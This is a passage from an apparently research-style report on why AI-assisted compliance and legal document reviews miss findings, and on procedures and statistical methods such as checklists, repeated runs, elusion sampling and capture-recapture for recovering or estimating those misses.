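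More time would presumably help, but the experiments give little reason to rely on it. In Lyell and colleagues' study, automation bias was no worse when prescriptions were more complex or when the students were interrupted. Time pressure did not change how often pathologists abandoned correct judgements, although it made the resulting errors larger. An officer with more time might use it to check the 16 listed findings more thoroughly, which would not reveal the six omitted ones.

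Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These were commission errors, and nobody has shown that experience protects equally well against omission errors.

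### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) points out that this requirement covers only high-risk systems. Like the other high-risk rules, it applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

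The Act lists job screening as a high-risk use, so the provider of the screening software in the running example will have to comply with Article 14. That article will not normally apply to the model that reviews the software's technical file, because compliance review is not on the list. A tool that helps judges assess facts and law, like the assistant in the California study, would probably be high-risk if a European court used it.

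Even where Article 14 applies, making reviewers aware of automation bias would probably do little on its own to reduce missed findings. In Skitka's study, teaching participants about the bias did not significantly reduce omission errors.

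## Which review procedures recover missed findings?

People who start from a model's list of issues usually find few of the ones it missed, so a better procedure has to get the model to list more of them. A company can change what the model must return, how it reads the document and how many times it reads it. Each change costs money or adds false alarms, and none recovers every missed issue.

### Giving the model a list of requirements

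An itemised review of the technical file starts by turning Annex IV into separate requirements. The model must then return a verdict on each one, with a quotation as evidence or, if it found nothing, the places where it looked. Four rows of the result might read:

| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The file states the system's intended purpose | Met | Page 4: "ranks applicants for office jobs" |
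| Test reports carry a date and a signature | Breached | Pages 118 to 131: every report has a date, none has a signature |
| The file contains a plan for monitoring the system once it is on the market | Not found | Checked all headings; searched pages 1 to 169 for "monitoring", "incident" and "after release" |
| The file describes where the training data came from | Cannot tell | Page 58 refers to the scanned appendix on pages 170 to 200, which the model could not open |

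A single-pass review might not mention the last two rows. Here the compliance officer learns that the model found no monitoring plan and did not receive the appendix, which might contain it. A wrong "met" is also easier to catch, because she can check the quotation against the requirement.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a paper on using verification to improve AI-generated answers, includes a prompt that tells the model to mark each obligation as satisfied or violated, citing evidence, or as unknown if the evidence is missing or ambiguous. The model must return exactly one verdict per obligation, which a simple program can enforce by counting. If Annex IV yields 60 obligations and the answer has 58 verdicts, the program can prompt the model for the missing two.

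The closest thing to a field test is the accounting-firm system that applied 240 control questions to 45 company documents. Roman and colleagues report a recall of 85% and an F1 of 78% for its final configuration, which together imply a precision of about 72%. At those rates, the system misses about one breach in seven, and more than a quarter of the breaches it reports are false alarms. Counting every "no evidence" answer as a breach causes some of these false alarms.

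Models seem to do better when they handle items separately. *Gavel* (2026), which extracts checklist items from long court case files, got better results from agents that specialised in particular items than from one agent that extracted many together. *RegCheck* (2026), a tool that compares published studies with their preregistered plans, splits the work into loading the documents, defining the items, extracting the relevant text and judging it. The paper argues that combining these steps in a single request prevents users from measuring how well the model does each one or giving a step to a person who would do it better.

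### Two methods that worked on clinical notes

The most careful evidence for itemised review comes from the clinical notes with one missing fact. Changes to wording, scoring and voting had all failed on these notes, but Fox and colleagues found two methods that detected some of the omissions.

One procedure splits the review into separate requests. A model first lists about 39 medically relevant facts from the transcript alone, without seeing the note. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then marks whether each remaining fact appears in the note. The procedure flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

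The other is a single prompt, written by an automatic search, that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. Any note that scores below 10 out of 10 is flagged. The prompt performed poorly until Fox and colleagues gave the model a large reasoning budget, which left it enough room to follow the instruction.

| Method | Notes with missing content flagged | Clean notes flagged | What a flag contains |
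|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Per-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

If half of all notes had missing content, about 90% of the pipeline's flags and 86% of the evolved prompt's would be right. The pipeline cost $0.45 a note, mostly for severity grading. The evolved prompt cost $0.046 a note, but the doctor has to work out what is missing.

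Both methods still missed most of the flawed notes. They did better when the omitted fact was critical, flagging 39.7% and 58.9% of those notes. When the fact still appeared under another heading, the pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes and the evolved prompt flagged four.

When an ordinary judge received the pipeline's list but gave each note one overall score, its discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Discrimination reached 0.786 with a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list. Roughly a third of the gain therefore came from having the list, and the rest came from judging each fact separately.

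Averaging the verdicts loses much of that gain, because a note missing one of 38 facts is still 97% complete. In one test that used the same verdicts for both methods, at a false alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of flawed notes, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%. The officer should therefore receive the whole table of verdicts instead of a compliance score.

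The pipeline was worse than the ordinary judges at noticing wrong content, with a discrimination of 0.661 compared with 0.939 for the best of them. This weakness matters for any review built on a checklist of required contents, because a false statement leaves every listed fact in place and a check for presence misses it. A company that uses such a pipeline needs a separate check for wrong statements. The evolved prompt did not have this weakness.

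The thresholds also failed to carry over to real notes, where the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with confirmed missing content and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, or 32.2% and 5.2% after Fox and colleagues reset its threshold. A company would likewise have to set any threshold using its own documents. False alarms may be less of a problem in compliance reviews, because a provider can't leave out something that Annex IV requires, whereas a doctor can legitimately leave a minor fact out of a note.

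### Requirements that are not on the list

An itemised review does not check requirements missing from its list, yet it looks complete because every listed item has a verdict. The risk is greatest when a model writes the list from memory.

Mariyanayagam gave two models 93 information-security risks and asked which clause of an international standard applied to each. From memory, GPT-5.1 named the right clause for 43.0% of the risks and Claude Opus 4.6 for 86.0%. With retrieved passages of the standard, GPT-5.1 reached 79.6%. For a newer European guidance document, retrieval raised its score from 0% to only 33.3%. Listing every requirement is a different task, but a model that can't name the clause that applies is unlikely to include it in the list. It is safer to write the list from the text of the rules and have a person check it against that text. Annex IV has nine headings, so this is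 a small job, and the company can reuse the list for every later file.

A checklist also has to fit the document. *FactReview* (2026), an automated reviewer of scientific papers, missed more issues when it asked the same questions about every paper than when it chose checks to suit each paper's claims. Adding checks for secondary claims to the tailored list raised recall by only 1.3 percentage points, with the same budget of time and tokens.

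No item in Annex IV would lead a model to compare the accuracy reported on page 31 with the one on page 142. An item-by-item review therefore also needs an open-ended search, at least for contradictions.

### Reading one section at a time

The best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, an open-source program called OpenAIReview, does its open-ended search one passage at a time. It gives the model each passage of a paper along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The model checks the passage against a fixed list of error types, and a separate request then updates the summary. At the end, the program merges duplicate comments.

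| Model | Planted errors found in a single pass | Found passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

Recall rose by about 12 to 14 points for the two strongest models and by more for the two weaker ones. The gain was largest for faulty reasoning, where recall went from 36.8% to 68.4%. All the models ran without reasoning, and enabling it might have provided some of the same benefit.

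This method needs at least two requests per passage and produces long lists. Users of the public version cast 1.44 positive votes for each negative one, so about 41% of the votes were negative. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

Splitting a text into smaller pieces also helps with tasks that require no judgement. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), models matched the units of Buddhist discourses in Pāli with their translations. When asked directly, they recovered 71.5% of the units from whole texts and 93.4% from chunks of about 850 words. Almost all of the difference came from the three longest discourses. On whole texts, an agent recovered 84.3%, and adding an audit step raised this to 92.1%. On chunks, all three methods did equally well, which suggests that splitting the text can provide much of the benefit of a more elaborate agent.

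### Contradictions between sections

Splitting a document can hide issues that depend on two distant passages. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tested this by planting four contradictions in each of four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence agreement. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

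Either one agent read the whole document, or five agents each read some of the sections and software combined their reviews into one report. Every model that could find the contradictions on its own lost at least two-thirds of its detection rate when the work was split. In a follow-up with Claude Opus 4.7, Fukui always gave the two halves of each contradiction to different agents, and detection fell from 87.5% to 15.0%.

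That arrangement is the worst case, since no agent saw both clauses. Fukui's scorer also read only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it may have missed some findings. But the size of the drop leaves little doubt that separating the clauses caused it. The combined reports could still confidently describe the document as sound.

OpenAIReview's running summary can help, but it may omit a figure that looks unimportant on page 31. A more direct remedy is to give the model the whole document in a separate request and ask only for contradictions. Fukui's result of 87.5% for a single agent is encouraging evidence for this approach, at least for documents that fit in one request.

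Files in a folder also need to be checked against each other. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude agents audit eight linked files of instructions for an automated system. Each agent got one file in early rounds, but later rounds paired a file that produced data with the file that used it, so the agent could check whether they agreed. The audit found 51 defects, 14 of which involved more than one file. The equivalent for the technical file would be to put all the passages about accuracy, or all those about human oversight, side by side.

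### Repeated runs

Running the same review several times and merging the lists recovers issues that the model finds only sometimes. If a model finds issue *i* with probability *pᵢ* in each run, the expected number found in *k* runs is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ].

Suppose the model always finds 12 of the 20 issues in the technical file, finds another 4 half the time, and never finds the last 4. One run finds 12 + 2 = 14 issues on average, and three runs together average 12 + 4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 15.5. However many runs are combined, the total can't exceed 16.

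False alarms accumulate too. If each of three runs raises two false alarms and none repeat, the merged list contains six, and precision falls from 87.5% to about 72%. Keeping only findings that appear in at least two runs would remove those false alarms, but it would also bring the average number of real issues found back to 14, because an issue found half the time would pass that test only half the time. A company that wants to recover missed findings should therefore merge the lists instead of voting.

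The benefit of repetition depends on how many issues are like the middle four. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model checked records of AI agents' actions three times each and took the majority verdict. One type of fault was an invented sentence in the agent's reply, and the vote missed 42 of these. Of the 42, 32 were not flagged in any run and 10 were flagged in one. Merging the flags from all three runs would have recovered those 10, but more runs would probably have done little for most of the 32. Earlier tests on scientific papers and patents found larger gains, so a company should try a few repeated runs on its own documents before paying for many.

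Calboreanu's audit shows why a run with no new findings is weak evidence that the list is complete. Nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. An audit that stopped after the fourth round, which found only 2, would have missed the 14 found later. Calboreanu fixed defects and widened the checks between rounds, so the rounds were not exact repeats, and some fixes may have caused new defects. Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two empty rounds in a row. Even that would not reveal the four issues in the technical file that the model never finds.

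### Different models

A different model may recognise some of the four issues that the first one never finds. If it always found two of them, a single run of each model would find at least 16 issues on average, which is the most the first model could find in any number of runs.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared using the same model for a second review with using a different one. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

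The second model's ability may explain much of this gain. In the 29 items where both runs worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. A lightweight second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better alone than Claude reviewing its own work.

The two models also missed many of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65.

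The paper lists several problems with Song's data. The 85 was among the highest results from all possible pairings, in which mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%. The answer key was in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the keyword matching may have undercounted Claude's findings. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 14-point gap is probably too large.

Larger tests also show that using several models catches more errors but still misses some. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the merged comments of six models covered 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, but six lists would take much longer to check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A strong model from a different developer is therefore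 a better second reviewer than a smaller model from the same developer as the first, but two excellent models may still miss the same issue.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With so many models and so few options, some of the 98.4% must be luck, but the comparison is still a good argument against voting. When models disagree on a multiple-choice question, nobody knows which to believe, whereas an officer can check a finding from a single model by opening the pages it cites.

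### Checks that an ordinary program can make

Some requirements are simple enough for a program to check throughout a document. A program can list every clause number and report each cross-reference to a clause that does not exist. It can also add up the rows of a table and compare the result with the printed total, allowing for rounding. It checks every reference in the same way, without stopping early, and takes very little compute.

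A program can find candidates for many drafting errors by comparing a contract's capitalised phrases with its list of definitions. According to Chen, Parker and colleagues, the contracts in *ContractScrub* contain about 1,500 annotated errors. Of these, 689 are capitalised terms that the contract never defines and 317 are defined terms written without their capitals, together two-thirds of the total. The program would also flag place names and lowercase words used in their everyday sense, so a model or a person would have to sort the results.

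Models can write such programs even for rules they apply badly themselves, as Chen and colleagues found with their word lists. Those rules were very simple, and a program for real contracts needs testing on contracts with known errors.

A program can also do the last step of an itemised review, which is deciding each claim's status. *FactReview* kept the collected evidence fixed and had either a model or a program apply the written rules for this step. The model overstated the support for more claims and missed more issues than the program did.

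Programs can't judge meaning, however. If a contract's clauses were renumbered and clause 9 now covers insurance instead of termination, a reference to clause 9 still points to something, so the program passes it. Catching most of the 130 wrong party references in *ContractScrub*, where the text may have "Buyer" in place of "Seller", takes a reader who understands the deal. A table that the software has converted badly will give a wrong sum even if the original was correct.

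### Asking for new findings

A second reviewer who only checks the first reviewer's list can't add findings to it, so recovering missed findings requires asking the second reviewer to look for ones that aren't on the list.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested a simple way of doing this. The model lists the contradictory sentences in a document, the software deletes them, and the model searches what is left. This repeats until the model reports no more contradictions. The documents averaged about 38 sentences, with one planted contradiction each, and the researchers joined some of them in pairs to get documents with two. GPT-4o's results were:

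| Procedure | Recall, one contradiction | Recall, two contradictions | Sentences flagged, one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 53.6% | 35.1% | 2.1 |
| Several identical requests, merged | 55.6% | 39.3% | 3.0 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 49.0% | 31.7% | 2.1 |
| Delete and ask again | 63.4% | 57.6% | 6.4 |
| Delete, ask again, then filter | 57.1% | 37.8% | 2.3 |

Deleting what the model had already found and asking again recovered missed findings much better than repeating the request on the unchanged document, especially when the document contained two contradictions. Deletion took about three rounds per document and tripled the number of flagged sentences. Asking the model to reconsider its own answer lowered recall.

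The filter was a final prompt asking the model to keep only the truly inconsistent sentences. On documents with two contradictions, it removed nearly all of the gain. One likely reason is that the filter's prompt contained only the flagged sentences, not the document. A sentence that reports 94% accuracy looks fine unless the reader can also see the 91% reported elsewhere. A prompt for filtering findings should therefore include the relevant pages.

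GPT-4o is an old model and these documents were short, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reviews. In a long file, deleting the sentence on page 31 also prevents the model from noticing that it conflicts with a third figure on page 88. Leaving the text intact and giving the model a list of known findings to exclude would be safer, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Song tried something close to it by asking the model, in the same conversation, for findings beyond its first list. That second list had the lowest F1 of the ten procedures in the study, but the score understates its value because a list of new findings can't get credit for the old ones. Together, the two lists contained 35% of the planted errors, compared with an average of 28% for one review. The same first review combined with a fresh review by GPT-5.4 found 51%. A fresh session with a strong second model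 seems the better use of the money, and that model can still be prompted for issues that are not on the first list.

Fukui's contracts and prospectus are close to real compliance documents, but the studies that compare second reviewers used code, tutorials, presentation scripts and short texts. We can therefore only guess how much a second reviewer adds on a technical file or a security audit.

### A workflow from the parts that have evidence

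For the 200-page technical file, the procedures fit together in this order:

1. Software reads in the file and lists every page that it could not convert. A person deals with those pages first.
2. Ordinary programs check the cross-references, defined terms, sums and dates.
3. A model turns the text of Annex IV and the other applicable rules into a list of requirements, and a person compares that list with the rules.
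4. The model returns a verdict on each requirement, with a quotation or the places it searched. A program confirms that no verdict is missing.
5. The model reads the file section by section for any other issue, with a running summary of what came before.
6. In a separate request, the model receives the whole file and looks only for contradictions.
7. A strong model from another developer repeats steps 5 and 6 in a fresh session. The software merges the lists and removes duplicates, without taking a vote.
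8. A model checks each finding against the cited pages. It moves doubtful findings to a second list, with its reasons, instead of deleting them.
9. The officer receives the findings and the full table of verdicts, including every "not found" and "cannot tell", and samples some of the text that nobody flagged.

Nobody has tested this whole sequence, and the gains from the separate studies can't be added together. Suppose the section-by-section reading and the second model would each recover three of the six missed findings in the technical file. Together they would recover 4.5 on average if their successes were independent, and fewer if both tend to find the same three. The false alarms, however, mostly do add up. Even a dozen readings of the file should cost little compared with the €7,500 that assessing one system can cost, so the officer's time limits how many procedures are worth running.

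A company that can't afford all of this should probably start with steps 2 to 4. The programs cost almost nothing, and the table of verdicts helps catch missing content, which single-pass reviews are especially likely to overlook. The whole-file search for contradictions would come next because it takes only one more request. A second model is worth adding when a missed finding would cost much more than the hours spent on false alarms.

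## How can missed findings be estimated in a live review?

Long before language models existed, lawyers had to search for documents without knowing how many relevant ones there were. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied a computer search system that two lawyers used to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of their questions. Two paralegals kept revising the searches until the lawyer who had asked the question confirmed in writing that the results were good enough. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents.

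About 79% of the documents that the lawyers received were relevant, so the results did not look wrong to them. They did not see the letters in which people called the accident behind the lawsuit an "unfortunate situation", because the paralegals had searched for the word "accident".

To estimate recall, Blair and Maron drew random samples from the documents that the searches had not returned. The lawyers who judged these samples did not know that the documents weren't ordinary search results. For most questions, fewer than 2% of the 40,000 documents were relevant, so the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected relevant documents to be more common. Their estimate left out any missed documents elsewhere, so true recall may have been below 20%.

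The lawyers may have mistaken high precision for high recall. To test this, Blair and Maron checked whether the searches the lawyers accepted at once had unusually high precision. Precision was 85% for those searches and 79% overall, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 40 searches, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

A current language model would recognise an "unfortunate situation" as an accident, but a better search doesn't make it easier for users to judge what it missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites a later experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51 to 60% of the relevant documents, when their average recall was 7%.

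### How legal document review came to test for missed documents

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other is entitled to see, known as responsive documents. A large company may have to search millions of files. From 2006 to 2011, the US standards agency NIST ran a yearly comparison of search methods, scored against expert judgements on samples of large collections. Keyword searches again had low recall. Grossman and Cormack report that two newer methods did at least as well as people reading everything. One used rules written by experts, and the other learned from documents people had labelled. Courts in several countries have since accepted such methods, which lawyers call technology-assisted review.

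The side receiving the documents still wants to know what the software left out. A common way to check is an elusion test, in which the side that ran the search reviews a random sample of the documents it is not handing over. A court-appointed expert quoted by the law firm Sidley says the sample is usually between 1,000 and 2,400 documents.

Courts are now deciding how to apply this practice to language models. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the court treated generative AI review as another form of technology-assisted review, according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). The court did not make LinkedIn disclose its quality metrics. As Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* explains, the plaintiff first had to identify a deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over. That is hard because the plaintiff can't see the documents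 the model left out.

On 2 July 2026, a court in the same district did order a company to hand over a sample of documents. A few days later, the two sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed on stricter terms, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Under those terms, anyone using AI to select documents must disclose the prompts and test a random sample of what the AI excluded. The parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be responsive.

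### Sampling what nobody flagged

The compliance officer can use the same test on the 200-page technical file. She has to sample passages the model didn't flag, because checking the findings it listed can't show how many it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that such checks can't even rule out the possibility that every unflagged passage contains an issue.

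The model left about 1,000 passages unflagged. Assume for now that each missed issue is contained in a single passage. The officer picks 200 of these passages at random, and an expert reads them and finds 2 issues. The **elusion rate**, the share of unflagged passages that contain a real issue, is therefore about 2/200 = 1%. Scaled up to 1,000 passages, that makes 10 missed issues. The model found 14 real ones, so its estimated recall is

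14 / (14 + 10) ≈ 58%.

The model actually missed six issues, and its recall is 70%. The estimate is off because of chance. With six issues among 1,000 passages, a random sample of 200 could easily have given a different answer:

| Issues in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated missed findings | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 5 | 74% |
| 2 | 25% | 10 | 58% |
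| 3 or more | 10% | 15 or more | 48% or less |

The officer should therefore report a range. For 2 issues in a sample of 200, the standard 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is 0.12% to 3.57%. That corresponds to about 1 to 36 missed issues, or a recall of 28% to 92%. The upper limit for recall is slightly too high, because the expert has already found two missed issues, so recall can't be above 14/16 = 87.5%.

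Lawyers often get narrower ranges for recall because their reviews find far more documents. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, reviewers find 3 responsive documents in a sample of 1,078. The review may therefore have missed anywhere from 60 to 810 documents, but recall is between 83% and 99% because the review had already found thousands.

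An elusion rate is of little use until reviewers convert it into a number of missed issues and compare that with the number found. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a useless review that returns nothing from a collection in which 1% of documents are responsive, yet has an elusion rate of only 1%. If a model returned an empty list for the technical file, it would have missed all 20 issues in the 1,000 passages, but its elusion rate would be 2%, within the 3% limit that the parties agreed in the *Cerebras* case.

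Lawyers also misread the "2% margin of error" that they often ask for. A sample of about 2,400 documents gives that margin, but it means two percentage points of all the excluded documents, not of recall. In a decision published by FindLaw, a company had excluded 590,706 documents, and its reviewers found 2 responsive ones in a sample of 2,397. Two percentage points of the excluded documents would be almost 12,000. The estimate from the sample is about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. Grossman and Cormack point out that nobody can calculate the real margin until an expert has read the sample.

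### What a sample with no issues shows

About a quarter of the time, the officer's sample would contain no issues at all. She could then conclude only that the elusion rate is probably low. If a share *p* of the unflagged passages contained an issue, the chance of finding none in *n* passages would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the **rule of three**. With 95% confidence, the elusion rate is no higher than about 3/200 = 1.5%, so the model missed at most 15 issues and its recall is at least 14/29 = 48%. An exact calculation, which accounts for her having already read a fifth of the pool, lowers the maximum to 13 missed issues and raises the minimum recall to 52%. Even a sample of 200 passages with no issues in it can't show that the model found much more than half the issues.

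The same limit applies on a much larger scale to research that uses automated screening. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of published tests of language models, excluded 980,323 records at one stage of its screening. Its author checked 200 of them and found none that belonged in the survey. By the rule of three, as many as 14,700 of the excluded records could still have belonged there. The author rightly says the check does not prove that omissions were negligible.

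A larger sample helps, but strong assurance requires reading most of the file. To show with 95% confidence that the model missed no more than one issue, the officer would have to sample 777 of the 1,000 passages and find no issues. More generally, ruling out *m* or more missed issues among *N* unflagged passages requires a sample of roughly 3*N*/*m* passages with no issues in it, as long as the sample is a small part of the pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no auditing method can do fundamentally better without assumptions about where the issues are, even if it chooses each passage based on the previous ones.

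They also warn against using the same sample to improve a review and to estimate its recall. If the officer rewrites the model's prompt to catch the two issues in her sample, she needs a new sample to estimate the new recall.

### Who reads the sample

The estimate also depends on the expert. If the expert notices only 80% of the issues in the sampled passages, the estimated number of missed issues rises from 10 to 10/0.8 = 12.5, and estimated recall falls from 58% to 53%. Experts also disagree about what should count as an issue.

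That disagreement is central to a dispute over one of the main tests of language models in legal document review. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool had found 88% of the responsive documents in a collection from the opioid lawsuits, compared with 64% for a 24-person team using older machine-learning software. Cameron predicted in *Gen AI TAR* that every vendor would be using the figures in its presentations by the end of the week.

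*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Both recall figures come from a random sample of 1,000 documents, 73 of which a single expert judged responsive. The AI tool had found 64 of those 73 (95% interval for recall, 78% to 94%), and the team had found 47 (52% to 75%).

The team and the expert also disagreed about which documents were responsive. The team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the team accepted. The AI tool's selections went straight into the results, while the older software's selections needed the team's approval. When Cormack and Grossman gave the team the final say over both, recall was 59.5% for the AI tool and 64% for the older software. When they accepted both sets of selections without the team's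 approval, recall was 88% and 97%, although the older software would have needed far more human review to reach 97%.

Cormack and Grossman own the trademark for a competing method that did well in their analysis, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their point about disagreement doesn't depend on which tool is better. An estimate of recall depends on the judgement of whoever reads the sample, so a second expert should read at least part of it.

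The expert should also judge some of the model's findings by the same standard. If the expert would reject 4 of the 14 findings that the officer accepted, recall by the expert's standard is 10/20 = 50%, not 58%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* likewise warns that sampling only the excluded documents can overestimate recall.

For this reason, Grossman and Cormack's earlier guide recommends a mixed sample of 400 documents that the review selected, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The expert reads them in random order without knowing which group each came from, because knowing would influence the judgements.

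### Issues that a sample of passages will miss

Random sampling of documents suits legal document review, where reviewers mostly decide whether a single document is responsive. It suits compliance review less well, because an issue may involve several passages or content that is missing altogether. An expert whose sample includes only one of the technical file's two conflicting accuracy figures will see nothing wrong with it. In a random sample of 200 from 1,000 passages, each figure has a 20% chance of being included, but the chance of including both is only about 4%.

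The expert could instead check each sampled passage against the rest of the file. This takes much longer, but sampling either passage would then expose the contradiction, which raises the chance of catching it to 36%. The officer would also have to adjust the estimate, because a contradiction with two passages is more likely to appear in the sample than an issue with one.

To check for missing content, such as an absent monitoring plan, the officer can sample from the table of verdicts in an itemised review, since a sample of passages can't include what isn't in the file. If the model marked 50 requirements as met, an expert can check a random 15 of them against the file. This estimates how often the model wrongly marks a requirement as met, but it can't reveal requirements that were never in the table.

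### Comparing two independent reviews

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then making a second catch and counting how many are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, they conclude that they marked about half the fish in the lake. The same method, **capture–recapture**, can estimate the number of issues in a document. Because it counts issues instead of passages, it can include contradictions and missing content.

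Suppose an outside consultant reviews the technical file without seeing the model's list. The model found 14 real issues, the consultant finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. If the consultant is equally likely to find an issue whether or not the model found it, she should have found the same share of the model's 14 issues as of all *N* issues in the file:

8 / 14 = 10 / *N*, so *N* = 14 × 10 / 8 = 17.5.

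Together they have found 16 different issues (14 + 10 − 8), so the estimate suggests that one or two remain. The file actually has 20 issues, so four remain.

The estimate is too low because some issues are easier to find than others. Suppose ten of the issues are easy and ten are hard:

| Issues | Number | Model finds | Consultant finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
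| Hard | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 10 | 8 |

Within each row, the reviewers are independent. For the 10 easy issues, the expected overlap is 90% × 75% × 10 = 6.75, and the formula gives the correct total of 10. It also gives the correct total for the hard issues. But both reviewers find mostly easy issues, so their combined lists overlap more than they would if all the issues were equally hard. This extra overlap lowers the formula's estimate of the total, which makes it look as if the reviewers have found nearly everything.

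The size of the error follows from how strongly the two reviewers' chances of success go together. If their average recalls are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *c* is the covariance between their chances of finding each issue, the expected overlap is *N*(*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*). The estimate is then roughly

*N* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*).

Here *p*₁*p*₂ = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and *c* = 0.05, so the estimate is 20 × 0.35/0.40 = 17.5. If the reviewers specialised in different kinds of issue, *c* would be negative and the estimate would be too high.

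Pairing two runs of the same model gives a particularly bad estimate. In the earlier example, a model always found 12 of the 20 issues, found another 4 half the time and never found the last 4. On average, two runs would find 14 issues each, with 13 in common. The formula gives 14 × 14 / 13 ≈ 15 issues, so the model's recall would appear to be 93% when it is actually 70%.

Capture–recapture estimates can be badly wrong even when the reviewers are different models. In Song's test with 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Capture–recapture would have estimated a total of 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors, about a third too low.

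Software developers have long used this method to decide whether to keep inspecting a program or design document. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists a two-reviewer version among common inspection measures. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method can assess a single item, which matters to a company with one technical file to check.

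With lists from only two reviewers, nobody can tell whether a large overlap means high recall or just many easy issues. More reviewers help, because the counts of issues found once, twice or three times give some idea of how much difficulty varies. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) names the three most effective estimators in software engineering, two of which allow some bugs to be harder to find than others.

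A company could now get four lists of findings cheaply by using four models. But no formula can count an issue that every reviewer is certain to miss, so at least one reviewer should be a person who has not seen the models' lists.

The officer also has to remove false alarms and match the lists carefully. If she counted two differently worded descriptions of the same issue as separate findings, the overlap would fall from 8 to 7 and the estimate would rise from 17.5 to 20. Wrongly matching two different issues would raise the overlap to 9 and lower the estimate to 15.6.

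### Planting errors in live work

A company can plant errors in its own documents to test a model, as benchmark designers do. Software developers have long called this error seeding. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether staff notice them.

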